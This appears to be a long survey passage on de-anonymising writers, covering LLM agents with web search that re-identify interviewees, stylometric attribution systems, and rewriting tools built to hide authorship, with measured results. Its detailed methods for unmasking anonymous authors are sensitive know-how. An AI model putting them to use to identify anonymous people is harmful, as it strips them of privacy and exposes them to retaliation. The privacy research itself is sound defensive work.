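Tianshi Li, who made the first attack on the Anthropic interviews, also worked on a defence. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) took 53 of the real interviews that an earlier attack had matched to a person or a small group. They sanitised these interviews in various ways and had three models with web search attack the results.

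The study measured usefulness by pairing facts about each interviewee's background with points the person made in the interview, which gave 4,758 pairs. A model then estimated how much of this information a reader could still recover. This measure suits interview research because researchers often need to know what kind of person holds an opinion.

| Treatment | Identified, out of 53 | Paired information kept |
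|---|---|---|
| Names and similar details masked by Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 97% |
| One rewrite by a model, brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| The researchers' own method | 0 to 7 | 72% to 76% |
| Random word replacement, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

Masking left half to three-quarters of the interviewees identifiable, depending on the attacker. Detailed instructions protected people less than brief instructions did, probably because the detailed ones also specified what the model should preserve.

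In the researchers' own method, a model with web search first works out which details could identify the interviewee. A program masks those passages, and a model writes several sets of vaguer replacements. Where it can, the program discards versions that are still too specific. It then picks the one that reveals least about the person, and breaks ties by choosing the most useful. A variant of the method that looked only for eight standard traits, such as age, occupation and place of birth, left 3 to 14 people identifiable. The main gain therefore came from working out which details were identifying in each interview.

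Most of the lost information was about the interviewees' backgrounds. With GPT-4.1 as the rewriting model, the version that looked for eight traits kept 75% of the background facts and 95% of the points the interviewees made.

Li and colleagues did not report how many people the three attackers could identify from the unaltered interviews. The starting figure of 53 out of 53 comes from how they chose the interviews. Searches vary from run to run, so the attackers might have missed a few people even with no sanitisation. The comparison between treatments is therefore more reliable than the size of any one reduction.

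The method replaces only the masked passages, so most of the interviewee's wording stays. Nearly all the interviewees could be protected from these attackers without removing their style. But the attackers had no samples of the interviewees' writing, and an employer with a folder of their emails would.

### Attackers who already know something

The depot manager already knows what happened on 14 May, so they do not need a search engine. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attacker. They gave a program three reworded facts from a record and asked it to find that record in a sanitised collection. An attacker who finds the record can read everything else in it.

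One collection consisted of patient descriptions from the US medical licensing exam, used in place of medical notes, and the other of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers measured the usefulness of the sanitised exam text by whether a model could still answer the questions.

| Treatment | Right patient description found | Exam questions answered correctly | Right conversation found |
|---|---|---|---|
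| None | 92% | 69% | 97% |
| Microsoft Azure's tool for removing personal information | 79% | 67% | 82% |
| Sanitised and paraphrased by a model | 70% | 67% | 74% |
| Sensitive passages made vaguer | 55% | 62% | 82% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 54% | 62% | 65% |

A model with no patient description answered 44% of the questions correctly, so the two strongest treatments kept about 70% of the descriptions' benefit. Paraphrasing did almost no harm on this measure, but for the conversations it lowered a score of how well the sanitised set preserved the mix of topics from 0.92 to 0.57.

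Xin and colleagues report that Azure's tool left 74% of the information in the patient descriptions exposed. With no sanitisation, the figure was 85% rather than 100%, because the attack does not always find the right record. The tool therefore removed only about an eighth of what the attacker could otherwise learn. The descriptions came from exam questions, which seldom name the patient, so a tool for removing names had little to remove. It might make more difference to real hospital notes.

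The researchers also trained a model to write artificial records under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output. Patients were hard to identify from these records, but the text was so garbled that a model using it answered only 42% of the exam questions correctly, slightly fewer than it did with no description.

The attacker could not have used writing style in either collection, because the three facts had been reworded and the attacker had no samples of anyone's writing. In a real hospital, the patient would also not be the author of the notes.

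In *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) reports a more favourable result for clinical text. He and his colleagues combined 15 programs for detecting identifiers and measured detection, usefulness and re-identification on the same documents. He concludes that replacing identifiers in clinical text has become "very safe" with enough detectors, though he qualifies this. The two findings may be compatible. Few patients have web pages describing their symptoms, so a stranger has little to match a record against once the names are removed. One of the patient's colleagues, who knows when the patient was ill and with what, could match it much more easily.

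### Writing style in the law

Neither the Privacy Rule of the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) nor EU data-protection law mentions writing style. Under the Privacy Rule, a hospital can de-identify a record by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify the patient. It can instead have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small.

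The list includes names, most dates, fingerprints and voiceprints, and it ends with "any other unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The health department's guidance gives the example of a patient whose recorded occupation is president of a particular university. A sufficiently unusual writing style might also count. But the rule protects patients, and clinicians write medical notes, so the question would arise mainly for text that patients write themselves, such as messages to a doctor.

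The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has no such list. It covers any information relating to a person whom somebody could identify, directly or indirectly, by means they are reasonably likely to use. The assessment must consider cost, time and available technology. A text without names can therefore still be personal data if its style or content makes identification practical, and its status can change as identification becomes cheaper.

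### When the content is bland

Attacks on content work best on people who have revealed something unusual. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, the system found 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places, at 90% precision, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Their web-searching agent identified 67% of 338 Hacker News users but only nine of 36 people who had asked for career advice on Reddit. Many of the career posts were about general software topics and did not mention an employer or a project.

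Occupation made a similar difference in the simulated interviews. On average, the attackers that Wen and Li tested confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors and 6% of the actors. A professor's university, field and publications together usually identify one person, whereas an actor shares a film credit with a large cast. Even the actors were easier to identify than most people, since everyone in the test had web pages about them.

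These low figures do not show that bland text is safe, because the attacks mostly could not compare writing styles. Lermen and colleagues mostly reduced posts to summaries before matching them, and the simulated interviews were not written by their subjects. The agents that attacked the real interviews started with no samples of the interviewees' writing. Somebody who posts about ordinary software problems for years without mentioning an employer gives attackers like these almost nothing to search for. But those posts could easily supply the several thousand words that a stylometric program needs, and removing identifiers would leave nearly all of those words in place.

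## Experiments that rewrite a text and attack it again

Rewriting changes the words that identifier removal leaves in place. To measure how much this protects a writer, researchers attack texts whose authors they know, have a language model rewrite the texts, and attack them again. Three studies did this between August and December 2026. Attacks on the rewritten texts ranged from less than a fifth as successful as the original attacks to nearly as successful. Much of this difference comes from which clues each attacker used.

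### Two attackers and the same rewritten blogs

Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, asked whether ordinary writing assistants weaken a person's style as a side effect. In their main test, an assistant heavily rewrote texts for clarity and professionalism. The texts were 200 posts by 50 bloggers, 80 emails by 20 Enron employees, and 100 news stories by 25 Reuters journalists. They averaged 190 words, and all were written before generative AI.

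Two attackers learned from each author's other writing and then picked an author for each text from the list. One was LUAR, the neural model that places texts by the same author close together. The other was a much simpler program that counted short runs of letters, single words and pairs of words.

On the original blog posts, LUAR named the right blogger 81.5% of the time and the simpler counting program 81.0%, compared with 2% by chance. After the heavy rewrite, LUAR's accuracy fell to 15% and the counting program's to 42.5%. Testing the rewrite only against LUAR would therefore have overstated how well it hid the bloggers.

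The counting program probably did better because it counts words of every kind, including those tied to a subject. The rewrite didn't change the bloggers' subjects, so if a blogger keeps writing about her band, the word "rehearsal" is likely to appear in the rewritten posts too. The 42.5% is therefore weak evidence that personal style survived. Malik and Awan also tried an attacker that used only function words, and its accuracy fell substantially, so the rewrite weakened the bloggers' style.

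The news stories show the same thing more clearly. LUAR identified 71% of the journalists from the original stories and 70% from the rewritten ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Each journalist covers a fixed beat, so a story's topic points to its author. The function-word attacker again did much worse after rewriting, which means that rewriting had changed the journalists' style but LUAR could identify them without their original style.

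Malik and Awan nevertheless treat LUAR as their main measure of style, citing a test in which they shuffled the words of each text at random. LUAR's accuracy dropped from 71% to about 21%, while the accuracy of a model that mainly compares meaning dropped only from 38.5% to 36%. This shows that LUAR depends on word order, but it is weaker evidence that LUAR responds to style, since shuffled prose is unlike anything in LUAR's training data and might lower its accuracy for that reason alone.

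On the emails, the counting program's success rate fell from 94% to 65%, which put it between the blogs and the news. LUAR's fell from 71% to 19%. Some of the original success came from sign-offs and quoted messages. With those removed, the counting program started at 85% and LUAR at 58%, and heavy rewriting still lowered their rates by about 30 and 39 points respectively.

Light editing hid authorship much less well than the heavy rewrite. When the model corrected only grammar and spelling, the counting program lost 5 points on the blogs and less than 4 on the emails, and the loss on the emails could be chance. LUAR lost 15 points on the blogs after a conventional grammar checker corrected them, compared with 66.5 after the heavy rewrite.

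Malik and Awan also told the model to improve the text while keeping the author's voice. This left more clues for the counting program but still removed most of what LUAR could use. A writer can therefore lose much of their identifiable style without trying to hide, even after asking the model to preserve it.

An attacker often has several posts from the same account. LUAR identified all 20 bloggers when it pooled eight original posts from each, but with rewritten posts its accuracy levelled off at about 50%. Malik and Awan conclude that pooling does not recover an identity hidden by rewriting. However, 50% is ten times the chance level for 20 candidates, and rewriting reduced LUAR's accuracy more than any other attacker's. For someone who posts regularly under one pseudonym, the pooled result is a better guide to the risk than the result for a single post.

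### Style and content measured separately

Many conferences require people who submit papers to review other people's papers. An anonymous reviewer's own paper is then among the submissions, often alongside its authors' reply to their reviewers. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) built a system that takes a review and looks for the reviewer's paper. A correct match narrows the reviewer down to one of that paper's authors.

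They used 298 reviews by 256 people from F1000, a publishing platform where reviewers sign their reviews, so they knew who wrote each one. They removed names, affiliations and signatures, but not every remark about the reviewer's own earlier work. For each review, the system searched a set of papers from the same broad field, typically about 414.

ECHO first uses a statistical model to score every candidate paper on 46 measures. Of these, 44 compare the review's content with the paper's abstract and the authors' reply. The other two compare writing style, using only the reply, because abstracts are short and formulaic and often have several authors. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna then compares the review with each of the 20 best candidates and rates how likely it is that the same person wrote both. The right paper came first for 34.6% of reviews and in the top ten for 63.4%, compared with 0.5% and 5.3%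 by chance.

Luna also did the rewriting. The light rewrite corrected mistakes and improved clarity but kept the wording and sentence order. The heavy rewrite put the review into neutral, formal academic English, changing the phrasing throughout but keeping every point in its original order. Top-ten success fell to 56.7% after the light rewrite and 49.7% after the heavy one.

Wang and Luo then calculated how many bits of information content and style each gave the first stage. In the original reviews, content provided 1.12 bits on average, which makes the right paper about 2.2 times as likely as it would be if the system spread its guesses evenly. Heavy rewriting reduced the content information by only 3%, to 1.09 bits, but cut the style information by 60%, from 0.43 bits to 0.17.

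These averages are small because many reviews reveal almost nothing. Identifying one paper among 414 takes 8.7 bits, so the reviews that ECHO matched confidently must have revealed much more than the average.

Some of the remaining 0.17 bits may reflect topic rather than style, because one of the two style measures is a neural authorship model that reads the unaltered text and can pick up its topic. For the other measure, Wang and Luo replaced about half of the words, including every noun and adjective, with a placeholder and compared 122 features of what was left, such as function words, punctuation and sentence length. Using those features alone, they ranked the right paper in the top ten for 19.5% of the original reviews. Writers' habits therefore carry over from a review to a reply, but they identify people far less well than the full system does.

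Wang and Luo tested LUAR on the same masked text, and it lost most of its accuracy. They infer that LUAR had been relying largely on topic, which fits the result for the Reuters journalists. (The masked text is also unfamiliar to LUAR, just as the shuffled text was, so neither test settles the matter.)

The light rewrite kept all of the content information (1.12 bits) and most of the style information (0.37 bits), but the share of reviews for which the right paper came first fell by more than a third, from 34.6% to 22.1%. The heavy rewrite lowered it only to 20.5%, a further loss of about five reviews. Since the bits describe only the first stage, the drop probably arose in the second. Wang and Luo had told Luna to consider habits such as punctuation and spelling, and a corrected review no longer resembles its author's uncorrected reply in these habits.

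If so, rewriting protected the reviewers partly because the attacker didn't know about it. Wang and Luo ran the same attack on the rewritten reviews as on the originals, giving style the same weight. On the original reviews, a version of ECHO whose first stage used only content had reached the top ten 59.4% of the time. Rewriting barely changed the content information, so an attacker who knew about the rewriting and ignored style might recover much of the gap between 49.7% and 59.4%. They might not recover all of it, because Luna received the full texts even in the content-only version and could have used their style.

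### Rewriting against models that know the author

The attackers in the third study had no list of candidates. Desai and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon to make the author's style harder to identify in texts from their naming experiments, without changing the meaning. Argon rewrote each text twice, independently. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors from memory, as they had with the originals.

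Attribution rates fell most for the reviews that the researchers and their students had contributed, from 41.2% to 15.6% for Opus 5.5 and from 40.7% to 15.0% for Argon. On Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 fell from 16.8% to 10.4% and Argon from 10.0% to 6.9%. The rates changed least for stories and research papers. Opus 5.5 could name an author for 34.7% of the papers before rewriting and 31.4% after, a difference of four papers.

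Papers probably remain attributable after rewriting because their datasets and citations survive a paraphrase. Reviews contain fewer such clues, but their technical objections should survive too, so the large drop on the contributed reviews suggests that the models had relied on wording more than expected. Rewriting a review to disguise the reviewer may also make the technical remarks vaguer, in which case some of the protection came from lost content.

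Only six people wrote the contributed reviews, and about 115 of Opus 5.5's 164 correct answers on the originals were for reviews by two of them, both senior researchers. So the drop to 15.6% may mostly reflect how well Argon could disguise those two people.

Rewriting did little to hide well-known authors. For 34 of the stories, Opus 5.5 had rated itself very familiar with the author. It named the author of 32 of these from the original text, and of 27.5 on average from the two rewritten versions. Characteristic plots and settings may be enough for a model to identify a novelist whose work is very familiar to it.

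The experiment did not use Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model in the naming experiments, as an attacker. If rewriting reduced its accuracy by the same proportion as Opus 5.5's, its accuracy on Reddit comments would fall from 31% to about 19%, still higher than Opus 5.5's accuracy on unaltered comments. The experiment also left out the ICML reviews, by far the largest set.

### Why the results differ

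The table shows results for the heavy rewrites by Malik and Awan and by Wang and Luo, and for the disguised texts in the study by Desai and colleagues. The last column is the success rate after rewriting divided by the rate before it.

| Texts | Attacker | Chance | Before | After | Success retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs, 50 writers | LUAR | 2% | 81.5% | 15.0% | 18% |
| Blogs, 50 writers | Counting program | 2% | 81.0% | 42.5% | 52% |
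| Emails, 20 writers | LUAR | 5% | 71.3% | 18.8% | 26% |
| Emails, 20 writers | Counting program | 5% | 93.8% | 65.1% | 69% |
| News, 25 writers | LUAR | 4% | 71.0% | 70.0% | 99% |
| News, 25 writers | Counting program | 4% | 91.0% | 81.0% | 89% |
| Journal reviews, own paper ranked first | ECHO | 0.5% | 34.6% | 20.5% | 59% |
| Journal reviews, own paper in top ten | ECHO | 5.3% | 63.4% | 49.7% | 78% |
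| Contributed reviews | Opus 5.5 | Near 0 | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | Near 0 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Journal reviews, naming the reviewer | Opus 5.5 | Near 0 | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | Opus 5.5 | Near 0 | 20.1% | 16.3% | 81% |
| Stories by 'very familiar' authors | Opus 5.5 | Near 0 | 94% | 81% | 86% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | Near 0 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

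Subtracting chance from both success rates would lower the retained share by six percentage points at most. (The 20.8% for naming journal reviewers is higher than the figure for all the journal reviews because it covers only 672 of them.)

A model can keep much of its success on rewritten text without posing a high risk. Opus 5.5 kept 62% of its success on Reddit comments but could name only about one user in ten.

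The two rows for blogs show that success on identical texts depends heavily on the choice of attacker. The kind of text matters at least as much. Attackers keep most of their success after rewriting when the subject points to the author, as with a journalist's beat or a research paper. On personal blogs, where people write about many different subjects, an attacker that depends on style loses most of its success.

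The choice of rewriting model seems to matter less. Malik and Awan mostly rewrote texts with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. LUAR identified 15% of the bloggers after rewriting with Qwen2.5, compared with 23% for the commercial model GPT-4o-mini and 21% for Gemini Flash, also commercial. These differences are within the margin of error. A writer could therefore get about the same protection against LUAR without sending a sensitive text to a company. However, a small model is more likely to garble details, so the writer would need to check the result.

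The instruction given to the model matters more, since correcting mistakes protected the bloggers far less than a full rewrite did. It is not known whether asking the model to disguise the author works better than asking it for professional prose. Desai and colleagues asked for a disguise and Malik and Awan did not, but their studies used different texts and attackers.

None of the attackers adapted to the rewriting. LUAR and the counting program had learned only from original writing, and Wang and Luo had set ECHO's weights using original reviews. Opus 5.5 and Argon received the same request as before. The success rates after rewriting therefore describe attackers who do not know that a machine has reworded the text, or who ignore it. An employer who knows which assistant the staff use could run their old emails through it and compare the results with the complaint, and so might succeed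 more often than these attackers did.

### Traces of a first language

Rewriting can also remove clues that only narrow the list of candidates. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained two language models to guess the authors' native language from a research paper's title and abstract, choosing from American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They tested the models on 1,200 papers about language processing. Other models then rewrote the abstracts, following instructions that ranged from light proofreading to fully improving fluency.

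Performance fell in every comparison. For papers from 2015 or earlier, one of the two models had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73 on the original abstracts and 0.46 on GPT-4o's rewrites. Guessing would score about 0.13. The rewrites therefore still contained a good deal of information about native language, which the model could use even though it had trained only on original abstracts.

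The average combines results that differ greatly between languages. The table shows results for the same model and the same older papers, averaged over the three rewriting instructions.

| Native language | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British English | 56% | 11% | 65% | 30% |
| American English | 70% | 77% | 60% | 34% |
| Chinese | 92% | 53% | 84% | 92% |
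| Korean | 76% | 77% | 81% | 45% |

After rewriting, the native-language model's accuracy for British English fell to about chance. Rewriting models tend to use American conventions, and the native-language model labelled more of the rewritten abstracts as American.

The model recognised as many Korean abstracts after rewriting as before, but only because it had begun to label many non-Korean abstracts as Korean. It missed nearly half of the rewritten Chinese abstracts, but when it answered "Chinese" it was right 92% of the time. Utami and Sasano conclude that rewriting removes many traces of Chinese but leaves the most distinctive ones detectable.

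Some of those surviving traces may come from the papers' content. Researchers in this field often study their own language, and a paper about dividing Chinese sentences into words is still about Chinese after a rewrite. The figures for single languages are also rough, because Utami and Sasano inferred each group from the authors' names and institutions and had at most 50 papers per language in each period.

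Even without deliberate rewriting, a writer's native language has become harder to detect. The same model's F1 score was 0.73 for papers from 2015 or earlier, 0.64 for those from 2016 to 2022, and 0.62 for those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT was widely available, and Utami and Sasano suspect that better machine translation caused it.

### Which habits disappear first

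None of these studies tracked a writer's individual habits through increasingly strong rewrites, so the order in which those habits disappear is partly guesswork. Spelling mistakes presumably go first, because even the lightest instructions include correcting them. British spelling also seems to disappear easily.

The best evidence about other habits comes from van Nuenen's *Voice Under Revision* (2026). He took 300 personal stories, averaging 244 words, and had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each one under three instructions. He then compared the originals with the rewrites on 13 measures of style.

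All three models shifted each of the 13 measures in the same direction. Contractions, first-person pronouns and function words became rarer. Words became longer, the vocabulary became more varied, and there were more commas and dashes. The same happened whether he asked the models to "improve" a story or just to "rewrite" it. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller, but it did more to stop the models adding flourishes than to stop them removing contractions and function words. Many attribution methods depend on function words, so their loss may help explain why LUAR did so badly even on rewrites meant to keep the author's voice.

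The rewrites also changed how people told their stories. The narrators looked back on events more and described them less as they happened, and they used fewer words such as "because" to explain their reasoning. A model can therefore alter some habits above the level of the sentence, even if it keeps the facts. Wang and Luo told their rewriting model to preserve the order of a writer's points, so their experiment cannot show whether that order would otherwise have survived. They also did not test whether the order helped to identify anyone.

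A writing habit can still help an attacker identify an author after a rewrite changes it. Suppose Ann uses 30 contractions per thousand words and Ben uses 10, and a model halves both rates. Ann still uses three times as many, and an attacker who knows about the halving can still tell them apart. If the model removes every contraction, that difference disappears. Van Nuenen found that the rewritten stories became more alike. He correctly matched 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their originals by style, and did little better than chance with Claude's and Gemini's. But he compared the rewrites with unaltered originals, so this test has the same limitation as the others.

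Punctuation changes as well. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared human-written scientific texts with a language model's paraphrases of them. The paraphrases had fewer brackets, more commas and possibly more dashes.

A model that rewrites a text also adds its own stylistic patterns. When Desai and colleagues asked models which company's AI had written a text, the models cited curly quotation marks and missing Oxford commas for OpenAI's models, and spaces around dashes for Anthropic's. If Claude rewrote the depot complaint, the result might contain spaced dashes, as the original did, but they would no longer be evidence about the worker.

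None of these studies tests punctuation alone after a rewrite, so they don't show how much it still reveals about the author. Darmon and colleagues showed that punctuation alone can identify authors, but they used unaltered books. In *Looking for the Inner Music*, Hicke and Mimno (2025) removed the punctuation from passages of novels to see how this affected attribution, but no model had rewritten those passages either. Van Nuenen counted commas and dashes without testing whether those counts could identify anyone. ECHO's 122 style features include the rates of 17 punctuation marks, but Wang and Luo tested these rates only together with the other features. Running their attack on the rewritten reviews with those 17 rates alone would largely answer the question.

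### Editing the machine's version by hand

People often edit a model's text before using it, which can restore some of what the model removed. Baumler and colleagues studied this with 81 people, who worked on texts such as wedding vows, apologies and letters of condolence. Each person wrote two texts unaided. For another four, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini the details and edited its draft to sound like themselves.

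As measured by LUAR, editing made the drafts more like the person's unaided writing. It moved them closer to that person's style than to other participants' styles, so people were restoring some of their own style, not just making the text sound less mechanical. But the edited drafts were still more similar to machine writing, and to other people's edited drafts, than to their editor's unaided writing.

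The edits that Baumler and colleagues describe include many of the markers that a rewrite removes. Participants changed American spelling to British, replaced "assistance" with "help", and took out em dashes. Some introduced apparent typing errors and unusual punctuation, and these nonstandard edits made each text more like that participant's own writing in particular. Participants also reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call", a small piece of content that an attacker could use.

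The study did not test whether an attacker could identify anyone from an edited draft. Its participants also wanted to sound like themselves, whereas someone hiding their identity would presumably make fewer and more cautious changes. Still, the study supports the suspicion that Buterin's corrections to his machine-translated document restored some of his usual phrasing.

Participants were also poor judges of how much of their style remained. They rated their edited drafts as just as representative of their style as their unaided writing, although LUAR measured a large difference, and their ratings correlated only weakly with LUAR's measurements (0.24). LUAR may be measuring habits that people do not think of as their style. Those habits could still identify a writer who wants to stay anonymous, so reading a rewrite to see whether it "sounds like me" is not a reliable check. If the rewrite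 contains a factual mistake, clarifying the original and running the rewrite again is probably safer than correcting the new version by hand.

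## Systems built to remove style, and attackers who adapt

Obfuscation software is built to remove a writer's stylistic habits, which an ordinary rewrite removes as a side effect of making the prose clearer or more formal. *JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes obfuscation from paraphrasing, which may keep a text's style, and from style transfer, which moves a text into a style chosen in advance, such as Shakespeare's. Obfuscation has no target style, so any result will do if it no longer resembles the author's writing, keeps the meaning and reads as natural English. These requirements conflict, because an easy way to fool an attribution program is to garble the text.

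### Writing many versions and filtering them

JAMDEC runs on GPT2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was already old in 2024 and too weak to paraphrase well on request. The procedure around the model does most of the work:

1. A program picks keywords from each sentence. One method takes the words that a language model finds hardest to predict, since these probably carry the content. From a sentence about the body moving calcium to a fracture, it took "stated", "needs", "of", "transfer" and "calcium".
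2. GPT2-XL reads the preceding sentences and writes many candidate sentences around the keywords. A penalty for similarity keeps the candidates varied.
3. One filter discards candidates whose meaning does not match the original, and another discards ungrammatical ones. If no candidate passes, the original sentence stays, or a simpler program alters it.

A user with samples of their own writing can also choose the candidate furthest from their style, though the experiments left this step out.

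Fisher and colleagues tested JAMDEC against two attackers, using essays and blogs by at most ten authors at a time. One attacker was a group of classifiers that measured stylistic features and voted on the author, and the other was a neural network trained on the same authors. On 49 essays by ten people, JAMDEC's rewrites lowered the voting classifiers' accuracy by 44 percentage points but raised the neural network's by 3.

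On blogs by ten people, JAMDEC lowered the two attackers' scores by 23 and 32 points. An ordinary paraphrasing model lowered them by 35 and 40 points, but it scored 0.46 on an automatic measure of preserved meaning, compared with JAMDEC's 0.67.

Fisher and colleagues rank the systems by the average of three scores: hiding the author, keeping the meaning and writing grammatically. This average can mislead, because JAMDEC has the best one for the ten essayists against the neural network even though it hid none of them from the network.

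GPT2-XL also adds claims that weren't in the original text. One essay warned that an ex with a grudge can do a lot of damage in a short time. In JAMDEC's version, the ex is "short sighted" and will do anything for revenge. A similar change to the depot complaint could make a true accusation false.

### Steering a text towards a group's style

*Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAMS, a system designed to make each student forum post sound like the work of a typical student who writes in a similar way. The researchers wanted to make the posts available for research, which ethics boards often forbid even when posts contain no personal details.

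One model reduces the post to bullet points, which keep the content but little of the style. Another turns it into a template, with labelled gaps in place of the course material. The system groups all the posts by style and finds the 20 in the same group that most resemble this one. It divides these examples into five sets, keeping each student's posts together. For each set, a model writes a new version of the post using the bullet points, the template and the examples in that set. The system then averages the style measurements of the five versions, adds a little random noise, and releases the version closest to that noisy average.

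In the test of SEAMS, the attackers had other posts by every student and ranked all the students as possible authors of each rewritten post. The score for a post is one divided by the true author's rank, so it is 1 for first place and 0.5 for second. The table shows LUAR's average score as a multiple of the score expected by chance. DP-Prompt is a paraphrasing method based on differential privacy.

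| Posts | Candidates | Original | SEAMS | DP-Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University forum | 6,231 | 70 | 35 | 21 |
| Stanford online courses | 10,626 | 200 | 88 | 54 |
| Stack Exchange | 5,702 | 124 | 55 | 30 |

SEAMS removed about half of LUAR's advantage. LUAR's average score on the rewritten university posts was still 35 times chance, but that is only about 0.05, because chance among 6,231 students is about 0.0015. LUAR therefore ranked the right student first for at most about 5% of the posts.

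When Li and colleagues limited the candidates to students in the same style group, an attacker that compared meaning instead of style did almost as well as before. Its score on Stack Exchange fell from 14.9 to 14.2 times chance, while LUAR's fell from 12.5 to 7.3. This is as expected, because SEAMS deliberately keeps the content.

The rewrites remained useful. Classifiers trained on them to judge things like a student's confusion scored at most 1.8 points lower than classifiers trained on the originals. Human judges also compared SEAMS with three other rewriting methods, and in about two-thirds or more of their judgements they found SEAMS closer to the original writer's style. Preserving style helps research on how students write, but it works against a student who wants to stay anonymous.

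The averaging step contributed little to privacy. A simpler version that produced a single rewrite from all 20 examples scored 34.5 times chance on the university posts, compared with 35.5 for the full system. Most of the protection probably comes from writing a new post from notes.

### Choosing rewrites for a whole account

JAMDEC and SEAMS treat each text separately, but an attacker may have many posts from one account and can combine the faint traces of style in all of them. *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* (Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer, 2026) presents AAST, a system designed for this situation. AAST summarises each post, has a model write four new versions from the summary, and discards the two closest to the original in style.

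The last step chooses between the remaining versions by looking at the whole account. The system divides the account's posts into two bundles and tries to stop an attacker from matching one bundle to the other. For each version c of a post, it calculates

L(c) = 0.6 × s(own) − 0.4 × s(others)

Here s(own) is the similarity between the bundle containing that version and the account's other bundle, and s(others) is the first bundle's average similarity to the eight nearest bundles by other people. The system selects the version with the lowest score. Suppose one version gives similarities of 0.70 and 0.60, and another gives 0.60 and 0.65. Their scores are 0.18 and 0.10, so the system selects the second, which makes the bundle less similar to the account's other bundle and more similar to other people's. When several versions score almost equally, it selects the one that shares the fewest letter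 sequences with the account's other bundle.

Ma and colleagues tested AAST on 250 Reddit users who had posted about financial hardship and on 250 bloggers. The table shows how often LUAR placed the right Reddit account among its top eight, which would happen 3.2% of the time by chance. KiP is an earlier system that trains a model to hide style.

| Treatment | 1 post per bundle | 8 posts | 16 posts |
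|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| KiP | 18% | 86% | 98% |
| JAMDEC | 8% | 42% | 75% |
| AAST, using the model Phi-4 | 4% | 32% | 61% |

AAST reduces an attacker's success with a single post almost to chance, but an attacker with 16 posts still identifies the account more often than not. AAST also worked against an independent attacker that counted letter and word sequences, which suggests that it did not just learn to fool LUAR, which it uses when choosing versions. With 16 posts, the independent attacker placed the right account in its top eight 22% of the time, compared with 79% for the original posts.

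Much of AAST's protection comes from choosing versions based on the whole account. When Ma and colleagues removed that step but kept the same model and settings, accounts with many posts became easier to identify, while the scores for meaning and grammar hardly changed.

On the Reddit posts, AAST scored between 55 and 73 out of 100 for preserved meaning, depending on the number of posts, while JAMDEC scored between 20 and 46. But about 15% of AAST's rewrites switched the tone from positive to negative or the reverse, which someone describing their own poverty might not accept.

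AAST also needs all of an account's posts at once, along with other people's posts to serve as the crowd. A platform or research archive has these, but a person who posts once a week does not, and cannot go back and change what they published last month.

### An attacker that advises the writer

The agent in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* identifies authors and shows what gave them away. It combines stylistic measurements with GPT-4.1's assessment. When half of the test articles came from one target journalist and the agent had 500 of that journalist's articles, it identified the target's work with an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for the model without the measurements.

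For the defence, the agent lists the features that contributed most to its conclusion and turns them into rewriting instructions, such as varying the sentence length or replacing a favourite technical term.

| Treatment | F1 score, one target journalist | Right name in top three, no target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 15.6% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 0.76 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.56 | 1.2% |

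Guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.5, so the guided rewrite removed most of what the agent could use. But the same agent had recommended the changes and then judged them. An attacker that relies on other features might still recognise the journalist, and the experiment did not test one. The recommendations can also extend to a text's themes, so some of the protection may have come from altered content. The researchers checked that the rewritten articles stayed close in meaning to the originals but report no figures.

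### Protection that varies by author

Attempts to hide authorship work much better for some writers than for others, which average results don't show. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) trained a separate program to recognise each of 25 writers of restaurant reviews, film reviews and blog posts. They then asked GPT-4 and a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to paraphrase the texts to hide who wrote them.

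A neural recogniser's average F1 score fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4's rewrites and to 0.50 after Llama's. GPT-4's rewrites lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.01 for one film reviewer, but only from 1.00 to 0.98 for another. Both reviewers had used the same tool with the same instructions, and neither could have predicted their result from the average.

Shokri and colleagues then looked for the feature that contributed most to recognising each author, such as frequent dashes or few commas, and told the model to change it. Against a simpler recogniser that measures stylistic features, this lowered GPT-4's average scores from 0.42 to 0.40 on restaurant reviews, from 0.58 to 0.51 on film reviews and from 0.68 to 0.55 on blogs. With Llama, the score for film reviews got slightly worse.

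The film reviewer whom GPT-4 had failed to hide shows why changing one habit may not be enough. The reviewer's strongest marker was the single quotation mark, and GPT-4 used fewer of them, as instructed. The simpler recogniser still scored 0.97, compared with 0.96 after the ordinary rewrite. Other habits, or the reviewer's usual subjects, were apparently enough to identify the reviewer.

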